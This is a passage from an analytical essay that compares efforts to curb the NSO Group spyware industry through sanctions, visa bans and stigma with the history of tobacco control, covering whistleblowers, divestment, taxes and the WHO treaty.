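Israeli military veterans also built much of the commercial spyware industry, including NSO Group. From 2016, researchers published evidence that NSO's customers were using its Pegasus spyware against activists and journalists. NSO still kept growing, and a 2019 buyout valued it at about $1 billion. This suggests that shame alone was not enough to drive away its staff and investors.

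In July 2021 a group of news organisations published a much larger investigation into Pegasus. That November the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, on a trade blacklist, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply them. According to CTech, Israel's export agency then became far stricter and mostly approved sales to Western democracies. Israel cut the number of countries that could buy such technology from 102 to 37.

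NSO's finances deteriorated quickly. In 2022 the managers of the fund that owned it described their stake as worthless, and NSO dismissed about 100 of its 700 employees. When its chief executive testified in an American court in 2025, NSO and its parent company had between 350 and 380 employees, roughly half as many as three years earlier. The press investigation and the listing came only four months apart, so it is hard to separate their effects, but bad publicity before 2021 had not caused a similar decline. The publicity probably mattered mainly because it helped bring about the penalties.

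WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for hacking about 1,400 of its users. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. That October, the judge cut the sum to $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. In June 2026, however, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said that NSO was still targeting WhatsApp's users (Bell, 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*).

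Governments are still using Pegasus. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used it that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. In Poland, prosecutors have charged nine people in an investigation of past surveillance. Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO itself had access to the data its spyware collected there (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company has said for years that it has no such access. If other governments believe Tusk, they may avoid NSO to protect their own secrets, whatever they think about human rights.

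### Where the staff went

In February 2024 the US State Department said it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware, and in April it applied the policy to 13 people. The policy affects workers and managers directly, wherever their company is registered. An industry source told Israel Hayom (2025) that losing an American visa was "a death blow and grounds for dismissal" for someone in high tech. The newspaper reported that NSO and Candiru had lost customers and employees because of American measures, and that other companies, such as QuaDream, had closed because of them. Its sources wanted Israel's government to defend the industry, so they had a motive to exaggerate the damage, but NSO's smaller workforce is consistent with their account.

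Some of these people stayed in the trade. Israel Hayom was told that dozens had moved abroad to work for foreign companies, including researchers with the rarest skills. La Marea (2024), citing the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, reported that Barcelona had become a favourite destination. One team there had come from a company in Singapore, and NSO's first researcher, who had helped develop the original Pegasus, led another.

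Others went into more respectable work. Shalev Hulio, who co-founded NSO and ran it until 2022, started Dream, a company that defends governments against hackers. The Intercept (2024) reported that he had also launched an AI research institute at Ben-Gurion University. In 2025 investors valued Dream at $1.1 billion, so his past evidently did not deter them. Hulio says he has left spyware behind. If he has, the industry has lost one of its most successful entrepreneurs.

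Nobody seems to have counted how many former employees took each path. Measures against NSO alone would probably not shrink the whole market, because customers can switch suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that governments had already moved from older suppliers such as Hacking Team and FinFisher to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) reports that the Atlantic Council's first count of the market covered 42 countries. Penalties probably reduced the supply of skilled people to particular Israeli companies and made some customers wait or pay more, but there is no good evidence of a worldwide shortage.

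Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to try to close the gaps between countries' rules on hacking tools. In April 2025, more than 20 governments backed its voluntary code of practice on how states should control and use these tools. Israel was not among the first supporters. The code may help governments agree on export rules, but it cannot stop a researcher from moving to a country that ignores it.

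The United States has also been an inconsistent enforcer. In December 2024 an American investment firm bought Paragon, an Israeli rival of NSO, for up to $900 million. ICE revived a contract with Paragon in August 2025. NSO also found American buyers, and in November 2025 it appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. An engineer who saw NSO lose half its staff might have decided to avoid spyware altogether, but after these deals the engineer could more reasonably conclude that it is safer to work for a company the US government favors.

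## What the tobacco industry shows about stigma and law

People who think stigma can beat an industry often cite tobacco. In 1965, 42.4 per cent of American adults smoked cigarettes, according to *Tobacco Product Use Among Adults*, a report by the CDC, the country's public health agency. In 2025 about 9.1 per cent did, according to early official figures in *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026). Over those sixty years, advertising agencies, medical journals and pension funds broke with the cigarette companies. But governments were also taxing cigarettes and restricting where people could smoke, so these refusals may have had little to do with the fall.

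### Who turned tobacco away

Some of the earliest refusals to work for tobacco companies came from advertising. In 1964 a committee convened by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. That year Emerson Foote resigned as chairman of the agency McCann-Erickson because he no longer wanted to promote cigarettes, and two other well-known agencies, Ogilvy, Benson & Mather and Doyle Dane Bernbach, said they would not take cigarette accounts. The tobacco companies had no trouble finding other agencies. Leo Burnett's agency kept the Marlboro account, and Marlboro became the world's best-selling cigarette in the early 1970s. Cigarette commercials stayed on American television until January 1971, when a ban passed by Congress took effect.

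Universities and journals acted later. In 1995 the American Thoracic Society's journals stopped publishing research paid for by tobacco companies, and the *BMJ*, a leading British medical journal, did the same in 2013. In 2000 the University of Nottingham accepted £3.8 million from British American Tobacco for a centre on corporate social responsibility. Richard Smith, then the *BMJ*'s editor, resigned an unpaid professorship there in protest, but the university kept the money.

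Ruth Malone, a UCSF nursing professor who studied Philip Morris's internal files, said the industry funded research partly to buy legitimacy (UCSF, 2004). She saw a contradiction in universities selling their tobacco shares while still taking tobacco money. Philip Morris had opposed such sales at Johns Hopkins and Yale.

Campaigners began pressing American public pension funds to sell their tobacco shares in 1990. Funds in only seven states sold them, though campaigners raised the issue in at least 18 others. A newer pledge covers loans and insurance as well as shares. By August 2024 it had 210 signatories managing more than $18 trillion, according to Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek (2024), in *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*.

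There is much less evidence about people who refused to work for tobacco companies. In 2013, University of Washington students handed out about 500 leaflets at a careers fair that Philip Morris was attending, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society (2025). The center also describes Berkeley as a prime recruiting campus for Altria, Philip Morris's American parent. The companies evidently kept hiring, and they could afford to pay recruits extra, as they seem to do for their chief executives.

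### Wigand and the documents

Jeffrey Wigand could expose Brown & Williamson, a large American cigarette maker, because he had agreed to work there. He became its head of research in 1989, and the company fired him in 1993. Despite signing a confidentiality agreement, he secretly advised the Food and Drug Administration. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company knew nicotine was addictive and used additives to strengthen its effect.

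CBS held the interview back because it feared a lawsuit. In November 1995 Wigand testified in Mississippi's case against the industry. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview a few days later. By then Wigand, who had earned about $300,000 a year at Brown & Williamson, was a schoolteacher on about a tenth of that.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal who sorted papers for the company's lawyers, had already secretly copied about 4,000 pages. The copies reached journalists and researchers in 1994, the year the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

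Tobacco companies had a legal reason to deny that cigarettes were addictive, because they told juries that smokers had chosen to smoke, and addicted smokers have less of a choice. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's files, quotes an industry memo that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have".

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, before Wigand had said anything in public, to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states did the same. Wigand's later testimony and the leaked papers made the companies much harder to defend, and the lawsuits forced them to release millions more pages. In November 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. By 2000 Philip Morris's own research ranked it among the least trusted corporations in the country,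 according to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, a study of its donations to AIDS groups.

### Why Americans stopped smoking

About half of the fall in smoking came too early for Wigand or the pension funds to have caused it. By 1990 the share of adults who smoked had already fallen to about 25 per cent.

Americans had been hearing about the danger of smoking for decades. *Reader's Digest* published an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952, and Congress required warnings on cigarette packets in 1965, as Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) recount in *The price of sin*, a study of tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares. From 1967, a federal ruling required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give free airtime to messages against smoking. Those messages largely disappeared once the commercials stopped airing.

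Researchers have used a computer model called SimSmoke to estimate how many Americans would have smoked if policies had stayed as they were in 1965. They calculated that by 2014 the new policies had made smoking almost 55 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Higher prices and the free broadcasts had each cut it by about 24 per cent. Smoke-free laws, help with quitting and spending on anti-smoking programmes had each cut it by between 3 and 5.5 per cent.

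These effects multiply. Price rises cut the number of smokers to 76 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, and the broadcasts cut it to 76 per cent of that, or 58 per cent, for a combined cut of about 42 per cent. A few years of broadcasts did as much as decades of price rises because a teenager who never started smoking in 1968 was probably still a non-smoker in 2014. The estimate for the broadcasts is less certain, since the broadcasts happened only once.

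About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 17 per cent did in 2014. If policies had cut smoking by 55 per cent, roughly 37 per cent would have smoked in 2014 without them. Everything else, including health news and social disapproval, would then account for only about five percentage points of the decline.

The model probably underestimates the effect of stigma, because disapproval also helps laws to pass. A city is more likely to ban smoking in restaurants if most of its voters already dislike it. The broadcasts worked by persuasion, too, although it took a government ruling to get them on the air.

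The 1998 settlement gives a rough measure of what the whistleblowers achieved. To pay for it, the biggest companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet, about a fifth of the average retail price. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, which describes a later version of the model, assumes that a 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking by 6 per cent among people aged 14 to 17 but by only 1 per cent among those aged 35 to 64. A 20 per cent rise would then cut smoking by about 12 per cent in the younger group and 2 per cent in the older one.

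If Wigand and Williams deserve a quarter of the credit for the settlement, they reduced teenage smoking nationally by about 3 per cent through higher cigarette prices alone. The quarter is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the effect of the settlement's limits on marketing. Still, this is a large result for two people, and neither could have achieved it by turning down a job.

Governments can also end their programmes. The Trump administration closed the CDC's smoking office and cut its advertising campaign featuring former smokers (Fortune, 2026). Smoking kept falling in 2025, perhaps because taxes and smoke-free laws, many of them passed by states and cities, were still in force.

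### What divestment cost the companies

When a pension fund sells its tobacco shares, other investors buy them, as happened with the shares sold during the campaign against apartheid. Divestment can still hurt the company if enough investors refuse the shares that the price must fall to attract buyers. The company then raises less money from any new shares it sells, which means that its cost of capital, the yearly return investors demand, has risen.

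Hong and Kacperczyk looked for this effect in American companies that sold tobacco, alcohol or gambling. Institutions owned about 23 per cent of their shares, compared with 28 per cent at similar companies in other industries. Between 1965 and 2006 their shares returned roughly 3 per cent a year more than comparable ones, and investors valued the companies 15 to 20 per cent lower.

A standard formula shows how a low valuation raises the cost of capital:

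*P = D/(r − g)*

Here *P* is the share price, *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors demand and *g* is the dividend's yearly growth. If *r* is 12 per cent and *g* is 4 per cent, the share is worth 12.5 times the dividend. If shunning cuts the price by a fifth, to 10 times the dividend, *r* must have risen to 14 per cent. A new factory that would earn 13 per cent a year would be worth building for an ordinary company but not for the shunned one.

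Stigma may explain only part of the difference, because investors also wanted a higher return for the risk that lawsuits would ruin the tobacco companies. But Hong and Kacperczyk still found a difference of about 2.5 per cent a year when they left tobacco out.

Other researchers doubt that divestment matters much. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated that at current levels it raises the targeted companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 of a percentage point. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 per cent of the American stock market's wealth, and others will gladly buy the shares they sell. They would need to hold more than 80 per cent to have a substantial effect. These figures cover all the companies that such investors avoid, which make up about a quarter of the market. More investors may avoid tobacco, but the effect would have to be more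 than 400 times larger than the estimate to match the two percentage points in the example above.

According to Columbia Business School, Robert Eccles, Shivaram Rajgopal and Jing Xie found no share-price penalty for shunned companies after accounting for differences such as size and past performance. But Han, Li and Onishchenko repeated an older study with newer data in *Shunned Stocks and Market States* (2021) and suggested that the extra return on shunned stocks had not faded.

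Eccles and his colleagues found that shunned companies, especially tobacco companies, paid more for new debt. Rajgopal attributes this to the smaller size of the debt market, where a few lenders who refuse make more difference. Banks may therefore have more effect by refusing to lend than pension funds do by selling shares.

Cigarette makers earn enough cash that they seldom need to sell new shares. A young surveillance company such as Flock relies on investors to pay for its growth, so refusing to fund it could do more harm than refusing to buy tobacco shares, provided other investors did not step in.

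Divestment can also be expensive for the seller. California's public pension fund, CalPERS, voted in 2000 to sell its tobacco shares. By June 2018 the decision had cost it $3.581 billion in lost gains, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly*. The fund had reconsidered in 2016, but its board voted 9 to 3 to keep the ban and sell its last $550 million of tobacco investments, according to Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*. Tobacco shares then began to perform poorly, and a later review credited the ban with a gain of $856 million, according to Responsible Investor's *Tide may be turning for tobacco*.

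### The treaty and the companies that survived

In May 2003 the World Health Organization's members adopted a treaty on tobacco control, which took effect in 2005. It commits governments to measures such as higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. By 2023, 151 countries had at least one recommended measure fully in place, up from 44 in 2007.

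Smoking has fallen worldwide since then, though more slowly than in America. The number of tobacco users dropped from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to the WHO (2025), even as the world's population grew. Cigarette sales fell from 5.9 trillion in 2008 to 4.7 trillion in 2023. It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused, because many countries were already tightening their rules.

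Tobacco companies' revenue has fallen less than the number of cigarettes they sell. Evans and colleagues studied nine of the largest companies from 2008 to 2023. The seven with full records sold about a quarter fewer units, but the combined revenue of all nine fell by only 8.3 per cent after inflation, partly because they charged more for each cigarette. Since 2016, charging more has become harder, and all nine companies' shares have lagged their home stock markets.

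New products have helped some tobacco companies. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, had revenue of more than $40 billion in 2025. The company reports that close to $17 billion of this came from "smoke-free" products such as heated tobacco. Its total shipments rose by 1.4 per cent, to 786.5 billion units, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Travel retail shines for Philip Morris International as smoke-free drive accelerates*. The company says it wants to stop selling cigarettes one day, but Edwards and Hoek (2026) argue in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric* that its results call such promises into question.

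Campaigners have long warned that the industry would replace its lost customers with smokers in poorer countries. In the 1980s American trade officials helped it enter new markets in Asia by threatening several governments with sanctions. The recent evidence is mixed. The Indonesian company Gudang Garam sold 28.5 per cent more cigarettes over the 15 years, but most of the multinationals sold fewer in total. In Southeast Asia, the share of men who use tobacco fell from 70 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2024, according to UN News (2025).

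### Where the comparison with surveillance fails

Smokers buy cigarettes for themselves, so when one manages the hard task of quitting, the smoker becomes healthier and richer and the company loses a customer. People whose faces are in a police database usually bought nothing and have no purchase to cancel. Warnings on a packet can persuade smokers to stop, but people who see a warning sign under a street camera mostly cannot avoid the surveillance.

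Taxes, which did much to reduce smoking, would also do little to slow surveillance technology. A cigarette tax raises the price for smokers and brings in money for the government. A government that taxed its own police force's cameras would be paying itself. It could tax the cameras that households and shops buy, but a legal limit on police surveillance would require officials to give up something they want without gaining revenue.

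China's tobacco industry is a closer parallel to surveillance technology. The China National Tobacco Corporation makes roughly half of the world's cigarettes. Investors have no shares to sell because the state owns the whole company, and the government that is supposed to discourage smoking also profits from cigarette sales. Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they write the rules for surveillance systems that their own agencies use.

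Tobacco lawsuits may be a better model for slowing surveillance technology than tobacco taxes. American states sued the tobacco companies to recover what the states had paid for smokers' medical care. Surveillance seldom leaves a state with costs like that, but it can be expensive for a city. In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search, and agreed to limit how officers use the results of such searches.

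The tobacco treaty also turned one kind of refusal into law by requiring governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Officials in member countries are therefore supposed to limit their dealings with cigarette companies when they write those policies. Surveillance companies face no comparable treaty, and Microsoft could openly support the law that let police in Washington State keep using face recognition.
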